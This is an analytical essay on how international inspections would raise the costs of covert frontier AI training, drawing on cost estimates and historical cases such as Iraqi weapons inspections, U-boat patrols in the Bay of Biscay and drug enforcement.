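A covert project needs extra staff to keep it secret, such as security officers, people to run a cover activity that explains its buildings and purchases, and managers who pass information between teams that can't talk to each other freely. There seems to be no published estimate of this cost for AI training. If it took 200 extra people at $500,000 a year each, they would cost $100 million a year, far more than the idle chips but far less than a standby site.

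The slower work might hurt more than the wages. At the failure rates that ByteDance and Meta experienced, the reference run would stop between 600 and 1,500 times. Because of secrecy, the engineer who sees a fault might not be allowed to see the part of the system that caused it. If that added ten minutes to each stop, the run would lose between 4 and 10 days. Ten days is about as long as monthly inspections would pause the run.

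More sites also mean more people who might talk. Rahman points out that a small team in one secure building could run a centralized project, whereas hundreds or thousands of sites need a large workforce to buy, install and maintain the equipment. To see how quickly the risk grows, suppose that each person has a one in a thousand chance of informing in a given year, independently of the others:

| People who know enough to inform | Chance that at least one does |
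| --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Rewards could raise that chance. The American whistleblower program for securities fraud pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalty, and Rahman suggests a similar program for unauthorized training runs. But Rahman rates such programs as having low effectiveness against a government, because a program run by one state has trouble reaching insiders in another. People in a secret state program may also have much more to fear from informing than an accountant at a bank.

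Only part of this overhead counts as a tax from inspections, because a covert program would have to hide from satellites and spies and prevent leaks by its employees even without inspections. Hiding from inspectors as well could add little overhead for a project that is already very secretive. It should add more for a project inside a declared data center, where the staff would have to meet the inspectors in person.

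### Cheaper engineering through AI agents

Secrecy also requires software, for example to run a project across separate sites and teams, and software has become much cheaper to write. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes converting about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), in the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the system behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, writing more than 800,000 lines. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

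If AI agents can do the programming for a covert project, a task that used to be an obstacle might cost less than leaving the chips idle for a day. Having fewer programmers would also mean fewer potential informers, which could be worth more than the saved wages.

In both rewrites, however, the engineers started from a working program and could test the new version against it as often as they liked. A covert project would lack that advantage. A state can test its precautions against its own officials, but it learns whether they fool foreign inspectors only during a real inspection, when a failure could end the project. It would therefore probably want experienced people to check the agents' work, which would offset some of the savings.

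Agents don't reduce the largest costs, either. If half of the 200 extra staff write software and agents replace nine-tenths of them, the project saves $45 million a year, about 2% of the price of a standby site. Agents also can't install or repair servers, which is the work that most of the staff would do in a project with thousands of sites. Inspectors could use agents too, to search computing logs and purchase records. Cheap software makes the labor part of the tax smaller and less reliable, but hardly changes the hardware part.

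### When another visit costs nothing

The responses differ in how their cost depends on the number of visits:

Total cost = one-off cost + (cost per visit × number of visits)

For a cheater that pauses training, almost all of the cost grows with the number of inspections, because each three-day stop wastes about $1.9 million of chip time. A standby site has a one-off cost of at least $940 million, and each additional inspection adds almost nothing.

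| Response | Cost for the reference run | Added by one more visit a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pausing for monthly visits | $5–19 million and 11 days | About one day |
| Extra chips to make up the lost time | About $100 million | About $10 million |
| Secrecy staff (assumed) | $100 million a year | Little |
| Standby site | $0.9–1.9 billion | Almost nothing |
| Many small sites | $3.8 billion, up to two years and a weaker model | Almost nothing, unless inspectors find a site |

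On chip costs alone, pausing a run is cheaper than keeping a standby site until inspectors have visited about 490 times, which would take 41 years at one visit a month. More frequent visits are therefore very unlikely to push a cheater from pausing to a more expensive response. Better inspections could do so on the first visit if the cheater believed that a paused run would still show up in the records. To tax cheaters, an inspectorate that can't do both should prioritize getting access to trustworthy logs over doubling its visits.

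The one-off costs matter less if the state plans more than one covert run. Chips that last four years could complete the reference run 15 times, which brings the cost of a standby site's chips down to about $62 million per run. These costs mainly hinder the first run, since the state has to pay them before it can start. An agreement that comes into force after the state has built its hidden sites may add very little to its costs.

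Inspectors can force a cheater to spend more by changing what they check. A project built to survive a chip count may need different equipment once inspectors begin to measure power use, and MIRI's memory limit would have a similar effect on anyone who had planned around the old definition. The other parties could write the agreement so that its technical body can add new checks without renegotiating the treaty. A cheater would then have to prepare for checks that don't exist yet, or accept that its expensive precautions might stop working partway through a training run.

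## Evidence from searches that caught little

No inspectors have yet looked for covert AI training under an international agreement, so estimates of the evasion tax come from calculation. Older searches whose targets usually got away provide rougher evidence. After some of these searches, the searchers or their defenders argued that the effort had slowed the other side down even though it caught little. People who have run an expensive search and found nothing have a motive to say this, so the claim is believable only if the hiding side's own records support it or there is a good estimate of what would have happened without the search.

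Four cases have at least some evidence of this kind: UN weapons inspections in Iraq, the hunt for Iraqi missile launchers in 1991, Allied air patrols against German submarines, and American drug enforcement.

### Weapons inspections in Iraq, 1991–1998

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors from the IAEA and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), had the right to go anywhere in the country. Trade sanctions would continue until Iraq had disarmed.

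In June 1991, Iraq trucked uranium enrichment equipment away from a site that inspectors were trying to enter, and soldiers fired warning shots while the inspectors took photographs. Mahdi Obeidi, a scientist who had led work on uranium centrifuges, buried plans and parts in a Baghdad garden. Iraq passed off its main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, as an animal feed factory until the truth came out in 1995, and inspectors oversaw its destruction the next year. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), which investigated Iraq's weapons programs after the American-led invasion of 2003, judged that Iraq had also secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

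Only part of what Iraq lost was an evasion tax. Iraq couldn't enrich uranium with equipment on a truck or parts buried in a garden, so it lost the use of both for as long as it hid them from the inspectors. Obeidi's parts stayed buried until 2003. Iraq gave up its chemical weapons rather than risk their discovery, so that loss counts as detection value.

Measuring an evasion tax requires studying the programs from the inside, which the Survey Group could do. It worked from May 2003 to September 2004, according to *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD* by Duelfer, who led the group at the end.

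The Iraq Survey Group found that inspections and sanctions had different effects. Iraq at first concealed its whole nuclear program. Aggressive inspections then forced Saddam Hussein to admit that the program existed and to destroy or surrender parts of it, according to the finding reproduced in SourceWatch's *Iraq Survey Group*. Iraq's ability to rebuild the program declined steadily after 1991. The Washington Times (2004) reported that Duelfer stressed how Iraq's ability to produce banned weapons had weakened under sanctions.

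Timing helps separate the two causes. The inspectors left in December 1998 and returned in November 2002, and sanctions continued throughout. If inspections had been the main thing holding the programs back, the programs should have revived in those four years. But Duelfer found no evidence that Iraq produced weapons of mass destruction at any time after 1991, and concluded that its ability to develop them had shrunk over a dozen years of sanctions, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. was ‘almost all wrong’ on Iraq threat, report says*. Missiles were the partial exception. Iraq could legally build them with a range of up to 150 kilometers, but the returning inspectors found a new type that flew farther and ordered Iraq to destroy it.

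This comparison probably gives sanctions too much credit. By 1998, the war and the inspectors had already removed most of what Iraq would have needed to revive its weapons programs quickly, so the earlier inspections still limited what Iraq could do after the inspectors left.

The two causes also depended on each other. The British Iraq Inquiry summarizes the Survey Group's view that Saddam wanted to end sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons. Duelfer, quoted by the Acronym Institute, called the decision to give them up a "tactical retreat" to get sanctions lifted. In the avoidance model, inspections provided the chance of detection and sanctions provided the penalty. The expected penalty is the product of the two, so it makes little sense to ask what share came from each. Without inspections, Iraq could have kept its weapons and denied having them, and it would have had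 little to fear from discovery if there had been no sanctions or threat of force.

Iraq is the closest of the four cases to an AI agreement in that foreign inspectors searched a state's facilities, some of which had both civilian and military uses. But Iraq had just lost a war and had little choice about admitting them, whereas the United States and China would have far more say over what inspectors could see. The case is also better evidence for detection value than for an evasion tax, because Iraq's losses came mostly from surrendering or destroying things rather than from working more slowly in secret.

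### The hunt for Scud launchers, 1991

During the Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and at Arab members of the coalition against it. The missiles were too inaccurate to do much military damage, but coalition leaders worried that Israel would retaliate and that Arab governments would then leave the coalition. Iraq fired them from mobile launchers, which were large trucks, in its western desert and in the south.

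*Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (Rosenau, 2001) describes the search for the launchers. Aircraft circled over both areas. British special forces searched in the west from January 20, and American teams joined them on February 7. Aircrews saw mobile launchers on 42 occasions but could locate the target precisely enough to release weapons on only eight of them. The Pentagon's *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, which Rosenau quotes, found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers.

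Yet the launches became less frequent, falling from 33 missiles in the first week, or 4.7 a day, to 55 in the remaining 36 days, or 1.5 a day. When claims of destroyed launchers were discredited after the war, defenders of the hunt pointed to this decline instead. Peter de la Billière, the senior British commander, said that the missions had kept the launchers from getting close enough to Israel to be effective.

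The decline is weaker evidence than it looks. Coalition aircraft attacked Scud sites from the first night of the war, so there is no launch rate from before the hunt to compare with. Iraq also had a limited supply of missiles. UN inspectors later found that it still had 62 complete ones. Together with the 55 it fired after the first week, that makes 117, which would have lasted only 25 days at the first week's rate. Unless Iraq was willing to run out before the war ended, it had to slow down whether or not anyone was hunting its launchers. If the coalition destroyed few missiles, the hunt could have prevented at most 62 launches, not the 115 that a simple comparison of the two rates suggests.

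Comparing launches from the west and the south is a better test, because the ground teams searched only the west. They stayed out of the far south because too many Iraqi troops were there. After the first week, Iraq fired at Israel from the west about as often as it fired at Arab countries from the south, so the ground teams don't seem to have reduced launches. The comparison doesn't show whether the aircraft did, because they patrolled both areas.

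Launches fell in the third and fourth weeks but rose again in the last. Rosenau thinks the Iraqis were hampered at first and then adapted. They had already cut the time to prepare and fire a missile from about 90 minutes to less than 30. When a British team spotted a launcher, aircraft took at least 50 minutes to attack.

The American Defense Intelligence Agency judged that the hunt had probably made it harder for Iraq to fire several missiles at once, which could have overwhelmed the defenses. The hunt also seems to have achieved the main purpose of the ground teams, which was to persuade Israel to stay out of the war, but it did so by reassuring Israel rather than by hampering Iraq.

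A search can also impose a heavy burden without achieving much. Rosenau's other case is the American-led reconnaissance teams that harassed the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route through Laos. The teams forced North Vietnam to deploy 25,000 troops to guard key parts of the trail. By one estimate, though, its forces in the south needed only 15 truckloads of supplies a day, and at least that many trucks were almost certain to get through. North Vietnam could therefore keep fighting despite the burden of guarding the trail.

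Covert training would be much more exposed than a Scud launch. A crew had to stay at a launch site for less than half an hour, while the reference run takes 97 days, more than 4,000 times as long. A cheater can't adapt by cutting the run to a few minutes. But Iraqi crews faced bombs rather than inspectors, and even bombs seem to have delayed them for only a few weeks.

### Air patrols over the Bay of Biscay

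The best evidence comes from the Second World War, because both sides kept detailed records. German submarines, or U-boats, had to cross the Bay of Biscay to get from ports in occupied France to the Atlantic, where they attacked merchant ships. Allied aircraft searched the bay for them. A U-boat ran on batteries underwater at about 3 knots, compared with about 15 on the surface, and had to surface regularly to recharge.

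According to McCue's *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay* (1990), a U-boat that stayed on the surface could cross the bay in 30 hours, while one that spent only 13 hours on the surface needed 125. Hiding from aircraft for most of the way made the crossing take about four times as long.

Between January 1942 and January 1944, U-boats made about 1,850 crossings. Aircraft sank 44 of them, or one for every 42 crossings, in 104,080 hours of flying. McCue's monthly figures, which come partly from the war diary of the U-boat commander, Admiral Karl Dönitz, show how the pattern changed:

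| Period | Crossings | Flying hours | Sightings | U-boats sunk | Average crossing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–June 1942 | 324 | 5,650 | 64 | 0 | 63 hours |
| May–July 1943 | 261 | 19,950 | 239 | 24 | 82 hours |
| August–December 1943 | 280 | 34,000 | 62 | 10 | 111 hours |

In the spring of 1943, Dönitz ordered U-boats to cross on the surface by day and fight back with anti-aircraft guns. Aircraft sank so many that he reversed the policy in the summer and told them to stay submerged as much as possible. The aircraft flew about as many hours a month as before, but sightings fell from nearly one per crossing to fewer than one per four crossings. The patrols were still delaying the U-boats, even though sightings and sinkings alone might have suggested that they were failing. The average crossing took over a day longer than in the early summer, and two days longer than in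 the first half of 1942.

A U-boat crossed the bay twice on each patrol, so the slower crossings took about four extra days. U-boats could stay at sea for a little over a month without refueling. They therefore lost around a tenth of their time at sea, close to what the reference run would lose to monthly three-day pauses.

McCue also estimated how much this mattered, using a model of U-boats moving between the ports, the bay and the Atlantic. The model puts the number of merchant ships that U-boats sank over the 25 months at 1,703, while the true number was about 1,650. McCue then changed one condition at a time:

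| Condition | Merchant ships sunk |
| --- | --- |
| Patrols as they happened | 1,703 |
| No patrols, but U-boats still submerge | 1,734 |
| No patrols, and U-boats cross on the surface | 1,848 |

According to the model, the patrols saved 145 merchant ships. If U-boats had kept submerging with no aircraft to sink them, they would have sunk only 31 more ships. The other 114, nearly four-fifths of the total, were saved because U-boats lost time by staying underwater. The evasion tax was therefore far larger than the detection value, in a case that comes about as close as any in history to measuring the two separately.

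There are two reasons for caution. First, the model is off by 53 ships even for the history it is based on, which is more than the 31 ships attributed to sinkings. This error should partly cancel out between runs of the model, but the exact split is still uncertain. Second, the whole effect was modest. The patrols saved 145 ships out of 1,848, reducing the U-boats' success by about 8%. Still, 145 is more than the 80 ships attributed to convoy escorts, and almost as many as the 156 extra ships that U-boats would have sunk if the French ports had twice the repair capacity.

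Germany may even have hidden too much. In a slightly different version of the model, with the patrols still flying, U-boats that always crossed on the surface would have sunk 115 more merchant ships than under the actual policy. More U-boats would have been lost, but McCue thinks Germany would still have had more of them than it could repair. A cheater that weighs its risks correctly never loses more by hiding than it gains, but Dönitz apparently did, at least if merchant ships are the right measure. A commander also has to consider the crews, more of whom would have died if the U-boats had made the faster surface crossings.

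Germany also avoided some of the patrols by refueling U-boats in the Atlantic from tanker submarines. Each time, this gave about ten U-boats an extra month at sea and spared them two trips through the bay. McCue estimates that without the tankers, U-boats would have sunk 484 fewer merchant ships. By that estimate, eleven tankers were worth more than three times as much to Germany as the patrols were to the Allies. The advantage ended in 1943, when the Allies used decoded German messages to find and sink the tankers.

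Early in 1944, Germany introduced the snorkel, a pipe that let U-boats run their diesel engines underwater. McCue estimates that the best Allied radar in the bay could realistically find a snorkel at 0.05 miles, compared with 5 miles for a surfaced U-boat. The naval history *Schnorchel U-Boats Operate in British Home Waters* describes how U-boats could then work close to the British coast in relative safety from aircraft. But aircraft still forced them to spend most of their time submerged, which slowed them down.

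The patrols are the best historical parallel for the evasion tax because hiding directly slowed the U-boats' work. But the comparison makes inspections look more effective than they would be. Aircraft attacked the U-boats they found, so a crew that stayed on the surface risked death within minutes. A government caught training a model would face a response from other governments, which might be slow or never come, so it would have less reason to give up a tenth of its time to avoid detection.

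### Drug enforcement as a tax

The idea of enforcement as a tax is best developed in drug policy. Reuter and Kleiman (1986), in *Risks and Prices*, argued that drug dealers are in business to make money, so they pass the costs of enforcement on to their customers. Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, restate the theory and examine how it held up over the following 25 years. They write that enforcement acts "almost like a tax". For example, if police seize a third of all drugs, suppliers ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that reaches users, and charge enough to cover the loss.

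The cost of illegality is very large. A gram of cocaine that sells for over $100 in Chicago leaves Colombia at a price of about $1. A courier company would carry a kilogram of something legal from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, while smuggling a kilogram of cocaine there adds roughly $13,500 to its price. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that the retail price in 1990 broke down as follows:

| Component | Share of the retail price |
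| --- | --- |
| Payment for the risk of violence | 33% |
| Payment for the risk of prison | 24% |
| Labor | 16% |
| Importing | 12% |
| Seized drugs and assets | 8–11% |
| Money laundering | 2–4% |
| Packaging, processing and storage | 2% |
| Price in Colombia | 1% |

Only some of these costs are an evasion tax. The payment for the risk of prison reflects detection value, because it compensates dealers for the chance of being caught. The evasion tax is mostly in the smaller items, such as paying others to launder money and packing drugs by hand because owning machines would be too risky. Smuggling costs include both, since smugglers charge for their precautions and for the risk that remains.

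If enforcement works like a tax, more of it should raise prices. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, yet the price had fallen to 25% of its earlier level. Even if compensation for that risk had made up only a tenth of the price in 1985, a fivefold increase should have raised the price by 40%.

Several other changes could have hidden the effect of enforcement on prices. Much of the fall in price came in the 1980s, when the cocaine market was expanding and may have become more efficient. Violence between dealers probably declined later as they aged, which would have reduced the largest item in the table. Released prisoners who couldn't find legal work could replace newly arrested dealers. Dealers may also have been slow to notice that their risks had changed. Falling prices therefore don't prove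 that the extra enforcement added nothing to dealers' costs, but they make it hard to believe that it added much.

*Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* (Pollack and Reuter, 2014) reviewed the research and found that prohibition itself raises prices far above what they would be in a legal market, but found little evidence that a higher risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises them further. The studies are few and have serious problems, so the second finding partly reflects a lack of evidence either way. Aziani (2026), reviewing Reuter's work, reports that lighter enforcement could achieve many of the intended benefits of prohibition.

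Additional enforcement has so little effect partly because seized drugs are cheap to replace. Replacing cocaine or heroin seized in the country that produces it costs as little as 1% of the retail price, and replacing it at the border of the country where users buy it usually costs no more than 20%. Heroin that sells for $500,000 a kilogram on the street might cost $50,000 when imported. If better border controls raised the import price to $75,000 and dealers simply passed on the extra $25,000, the street price would rise by about 5%. It could rise by as much as 50% if dealers' other costs, such as theft by employees, grew in proportion to the value of the drug. Caulkins and Reuter say that the data are not sufficient to determine which is closer to the truth.

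Traffickers may also take most of their precautions as soon as there is any serious enforcement. Caulkins and Reuter suggest that halving border enforcement might make no difference, because the remaining half could be enough to keep smugglers paying for expensive precautions. The same would be true of a covert AI program that had already made its one-off preparations for inspections.

In most other ways, the drug trade is a poor guide to covert training. About a million Americans sell cocaine in a year, and the police can arrest many of them without affecting the supply much. Only a few governments could attempt the reference run, and $940 million of chips is much harder to replace than a shipment of cocaine, especially if other countries track chip sales. A drug market that is just starting might be a better comparison. Caulkins and Reuter think enforcement may work better there, because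 the police can concentrate on a few sellers and smugglers run the highest risk of arrest the first few times they try a new route. They admit this is hard to prove, since a market that never grew leaves almost no evidence.

### When hiding stops the work

The evasion tax was highest where nobody could hide and work at full speed at the same time. A U-boat could not be both hard to find and fast, and a centrifuge hidden in a garden could not enrich uranium. Evasion was easier for Scud crews, who needed to be exposed only briefly, and for drug dealers, who could replace what they lost at low cost. In both cases, the search probably changed how they worked more than how much they did.

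Whether inspections slow covert training depends on what inspectors can check. A cheater that has to pause its chips to pass an inspection loses that time, as a U-boat did when it submerged, but a cheater loses no time if inspectors only count chips.

Cheaters and inspectors would also learn from experience. McCue estimated how the success of the Allied search changed after each new radar, receiver or tactic. On average, the side that introduced something new lost its advantage within one to two months, and major innovations appeared roughly every five months. These estimates are based on only two years of uneven data. If they were a fair guide to AI inspections, a new check might stop working before the 97-day reference run had finished.

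Secrecy can make a government slower to adapt, though. In early 1943, the German air force recovered a new type of British radar from a crashed bomber. The navy took about six more months to realize that aircraft were using this radar to find its U-boats, and meanwhile it blamed infrared detectors and radio waves from its own equipment. The delay may have had little effect on shipping losses. In McCue's model, an effective warning receiver in April 1943 would have let U-boats sink only seven more merchant ships. Refueling and repairs, which determined how long U-boats could spend at sea, had a much larger effect.

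## Costs to compliant developers and the risk of false reassurance

AI inspectors would probably spend most of their time at data centers where nobody is cheating, and some of the burden of the visits would fall on those sites. Allied air patrols over the Bay of Biscay did not have this problem, because every U-boat they slowed down was an enemy. The fifth premise of the argument for an evasion tax was that inspections burden compliant parties much less than cheaters. Even if that is true, inspections could do net harm by giving false reassurance or by driving cheaters to places that are harder to watch.

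### What a visit costs an honest developer

No one seems to have published measurements of how much arms inspections burden their hosts. Lippitz and Strait mention the expense of hosting and the possible loss of sensitive information, but give no figures. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider the budget for inspections negligible compared with the cost of weapons or war.

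A rough estimate of the cost to AI developers is also small. Suppose each visit stops work for six hours at a site with 30,000 H100-equivalents and occupies ten employees for two days. If an idle day costs $640,000 and an employee costs $2,000 a day, the visit costs about $200,000. Monthly visits would cost $2.4 million a year, or about 0.3% of the price of the chips.

Other industries work under closer inspection than this. Scher and colleagues point out that the American nuclear regulator places two resident inspectors in every commercial power plant, and that American meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site.

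Restricting how chips run could cost much more than visits. The MIRI draft would let its technical body limit the chips' speed, numerical precision and connections to each other, so that monitors can tell training from permitted work. Limits that slowed the site by 10% all year would waste about $23 million of chip time, roughly ten times the cost of monthly visits.

The loss of secrets is harder to estimate in money, and companies may oppose inspections to prevent it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets. The paper recommends inspecting only the largest clusters.

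### Comparing the tax with the burden

One way to test an inspection schedule is to divide the evasion tax by the burden on a compliant developer:

Ratio = days that a cheater loses beyond the ordinary burden of hosting ÷ days that an honest developer loses over the same period

Suppose that a visit with notice costs an honest developer a quarter of a day, because it can schedule maintenance for that time and cover up sensitive work beforehand. A visit without notice costs it a full day. For the cheater, the earlier assumptions still apply: it pauses for three days per visit if it gets notice, and otherwise takes constant precautions that slow it by 10%. For the reference run, this gives:

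| Schedule | Evasion tax | Honest developer's loss | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 visits a year, with notice | 1.5 days | 0.14 days | 11 |
| 2 visits a year, without notice | 10.8 days | 0.6 days | 18 |
| 12 visits a year, with notice | 9.7 days | 0.9 days | 11 |
| 12 visits a year, without notice | 10.8 days | 3.5 days | 3 |

Surprise visits give the best return for the burden they place on honest developers when there are only a few, and the worst when they are frequent. Once a cheater is taking constant precautions, more visits add to that burden but barely increase the tax on covert training.

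A small slowdown for honest developers could reverse the ranking. If having to guard its secrets every day in case inspectors arrived slowed an honest developer by just 1%, the ratio for two surprise visits a year would fall from 18 to about 6, and announced visits would be the better choice.

These ratios also compare one cheater with one honest developer. If inspectors visit 50 honest sites for every cheating site, a ratio of 11 means the honest sites together lose about 4.5 days for each day of tax on the cheater. Inspecting only the largest clusters would reduce that total.

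Limiting what inspectors can see protects secrets, but it can also remove the tax on covert training, for example if inspectors may only count chips. The most useful limits hide what inspectors don't need to know and leave evidence of a violation visible. The 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, had such a limit. According to Coe and Vaynman, American negotiators proposed a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

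The MIRI draft also allows for secrecy. Both the inspected party and the party requesting a challenge inspection must approve the inspectors, and military or intelligence sites might get more automated monitoring and less physical access. Scher and colleagues admit that different rules for different sites could look unfair. Such rules could also create a weak point, since a cheating government would prefer to work wherever foreign inspectors see least.

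### When sufficient access is too much

Some agreements may be impossible because no level of access is acceptable to both sides. Coe and Vaynman explain this with a model in which one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns, for example by attacking, than keep the agreement.

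If we ignore the discounting of future payoffs, cheating doesn't pay when:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within a given period, G is the gain from success and k is the cost of trying. S is the value the agreement creates, which the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance and withdraw after a violation. The chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded is τ. The model assumes that everyone notices the new weapons once an attempt succeeds.

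If λ is 10%, G is 10, k is 0.45 and S is 1, monitors need at least a 50% chance of detecting an attempt. No agreement is possible if access that gives them more than a 40% chance would expose the inspected state's secrets.

Coe and Vaynman treat the cost of arming as fixed, but an evasion tax would add to it. A tax of 0.18 would raise that cost, k, to 0.63 and lower the required chance of detection to 30%. Access that gave monitors a 30–40% chance of detection would then satisfy both states. The tax could therefore make a less intrusive agreement workable, provided that a cheater still feared inspectors with so little access enough to bear the cost of evasion.

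Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in three historical periods:

- **Between the world wars:** The great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces. Britain opposed the inspections those limits would have needed, partly because they would have exposed how small its stocks of war material were.
- **The Cold War:** The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for the INF missiles, then decided that it could not accept such visits itself. The final treaty allowed narrower ones.
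- **Iraq after 1991:** The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programs also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such security offices or his palaces.

American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspections as a sign that it still had weapons programs, although it had suspended them by 1996. Some AI proposals suggest treating refusal of an inspection as a violation, which could lead to the same mistake about a government that was only protecting its secrets.

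Daley applies the argument to computing clusters. Inspectors who check a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilize its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. They could store the data and analyze it later with better AI. Daley expects a vicious cycle in which governments restrict access because they fear spying, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and those doubts lead to demands for more access. To slow the cycle, Daley wants monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected party check what the monitors kept.

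Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral third party that reports only whether a state is complying. The UN inspectors in Iraq were supposed to be neutral, but the CIA reportedly penetrated their teams. Keeping secrets out of the inspected buildings may be more reliable. Scher and Thiergart propose moving AI chips into a few facilities to make monitoring simpler. If those facilities did no military work, inspectors would also have fewer secrets to discover.

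### Inspections that find nothing

An inspection that finds nothing can weaken the case for acting on other evidence. Lippitz and Strait compare a government that relies on satellites and other intelligence with one that can also request inspections. The first government responds if it directly detects a prohibited item, and ignores weaker evidence. The second requests an inspection after either kind of evidence, and responds only if something then confirms the violation.

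Let s be the chance that a violation produces strong evidence, w the chance that it produces only weak evidence, and c the chance of confirmation. The chance of a response to cheating, x, is then:

Without inspections: x = s

With inspections: x = (s + w) × c

Inspections therefore increase the chance of a response only if c is greater than s ÷ (s + w). If s is 30% and w is 40%, c has to exceed 43%. If the state can usually remove or hide the evidence before inspectors arrive, so that they find it only 20% of the time, the chance of a response falls from 30% to 14%.

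That drop could cancel most of an evasion tax. In the earlier example, getting caught reduced the state's payoff by 0.8, so the lower chance of a response would raise its expected payoff from cheating by about 0.13, nearly as much as an evasion tax of 0.15 would lower it.

Lippitz and Strait argue that inspections may still help, partly because satellites may detect a state moving the evidence. If satellites detected this in 30% of the cases that inspectors missed, c would rise to 44% and the chance of a response would be 31%, slightly higher than without inspections.

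This is less reassuring for AI training than for missiles. Moving thousands of chips might attract attention, but a developer can stop a training run without moving anything a satellite could see.

The second reason is that visits can clear an honest state, which makes compliance more attractive. But if false accusations were already rare, the gain would be small. In the earlier example, where the other side recognized compliance 95% of the time, eliminating false accusations would lower the chance of detection needed for deterrence only from 42% to about 38%.

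Governments could avoid most of the problem by continuing to act on strong evidence whatever the inspectors report. The chance of a response would then be s + wc, or 38% in the example, and inspections could only increase it. But sanctions would be politically hard to justify against a country that inspectors had just visited without finding anything.

Publishing how likely a visit is to reveal a violation might reduce false reassurance. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a site is hiding a covert training run. If a visit with a 20% chance of revealing such a run finds nothing, the government should still think the chance is 44%. If the visit had a 90% chance of revealing it, the estimate should fall to 9%. Ten clean visits of the weaker kind would be nearly as convincing, unless the same precautions could defeat all of them.

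### Cheating that moves elsewhere

Better inspections of declared sites give cheaters a reason to use undeclared ones. *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang 2008) describes a similar response in the Philippines, where customs officials tightened enforcement against one way of avoiding import duties. The change applied only to shipments from certain countries, so Yang could compare them with other shipments. Importers used the targeted method less, but many switched to another, and Yang could not rule out that total avoidance stayed the same.

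Switching was more common for goods with high tariffs and large import volumes. *Can Enforcement Backfire?* interprets this as a sign that switching had a fixed cost that only importers with enough at stake would pay. If cheaters on an AI agreement behaved similarly, stricter inspections might stop minor violations at declared sites but push the most ambitious violations out of sight.

Whether that helps depends on how much smaller and slower the hidden project has to be. Suppose that monthly random visits to a declared site each have a 50% chance of revealing the reference run, which gives inspectors an 80% chance of catching it. The state moves to an undeclared site but can get only 10,000 chips there, so training takes 290 days instead of 97, and the other parties gain more than six months. But to keep the same chance of detection, their intelligence services would have to find such sites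 in six months on average.

If each visit had only a 10% chance of revealing the run, inspectors would catch it 27% of the time. Intelligence services that took two and a half years on average to find a hidden site would be just as likely to catch the slower project at that site. Moving the work therefore helps the other parties most when inspections of declared sites are weak. But if the state could get all 30,000 chips into the hidden site, the run would take 97 days, as it would at a declared site, and the same intelligence services would find it only 10% of the time.

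Scher and Thiergart doubt that governments can rely on finding secret data centers. They think searches might find sites with more than 50,000 chips, which is more than the reference run needs, but that smaller amounts of AI hardware would probably be too easy to hide. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about finding sites with 10,000 chips. Neither estimate is based on a test against a government that was trying to hide its data centers.

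Tracking chips is more promising. Scher and Thiergart note that fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data center. A cheater that cannot get enough untracked chips has to accept a small, slow project or spread its work over many sites, which costs billions of dollars at the scale of the reference run. Without chip tracking, random inspections of declared sites might mostly move violations to undeclared ones.

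AI companies could exploit the same gap. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can evade almost any limit on AI research by doing the prohibited work on compute that nobody monitors effectively.

### Continuous monitoring and compute audits

The money for inspectors could instead pay for equipment that monitors continuously. Two teams at a research event in April 2026 studied how past treaties made this choice, using Uppsala University's database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 1959 to 2015. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-country agreements. Agreements among more countries used an international body nearly half the time.

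Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, found that inspection bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did. They recommend that an AI treaty also rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with visits as a backstop. They would also let unusual computing activity trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because states often avoid accusing a violator that has a powerful ally.

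The data show which mechanisms negotiators chose but don't measure how well they worked. International bodies account for only about 21 of the 99 mechanisms, and some of them monitor things that remote sensors detect well, such as the shock waves from nuclear tests. The figures are therefore weak evidence that sensors would catch more covert training than visits would.

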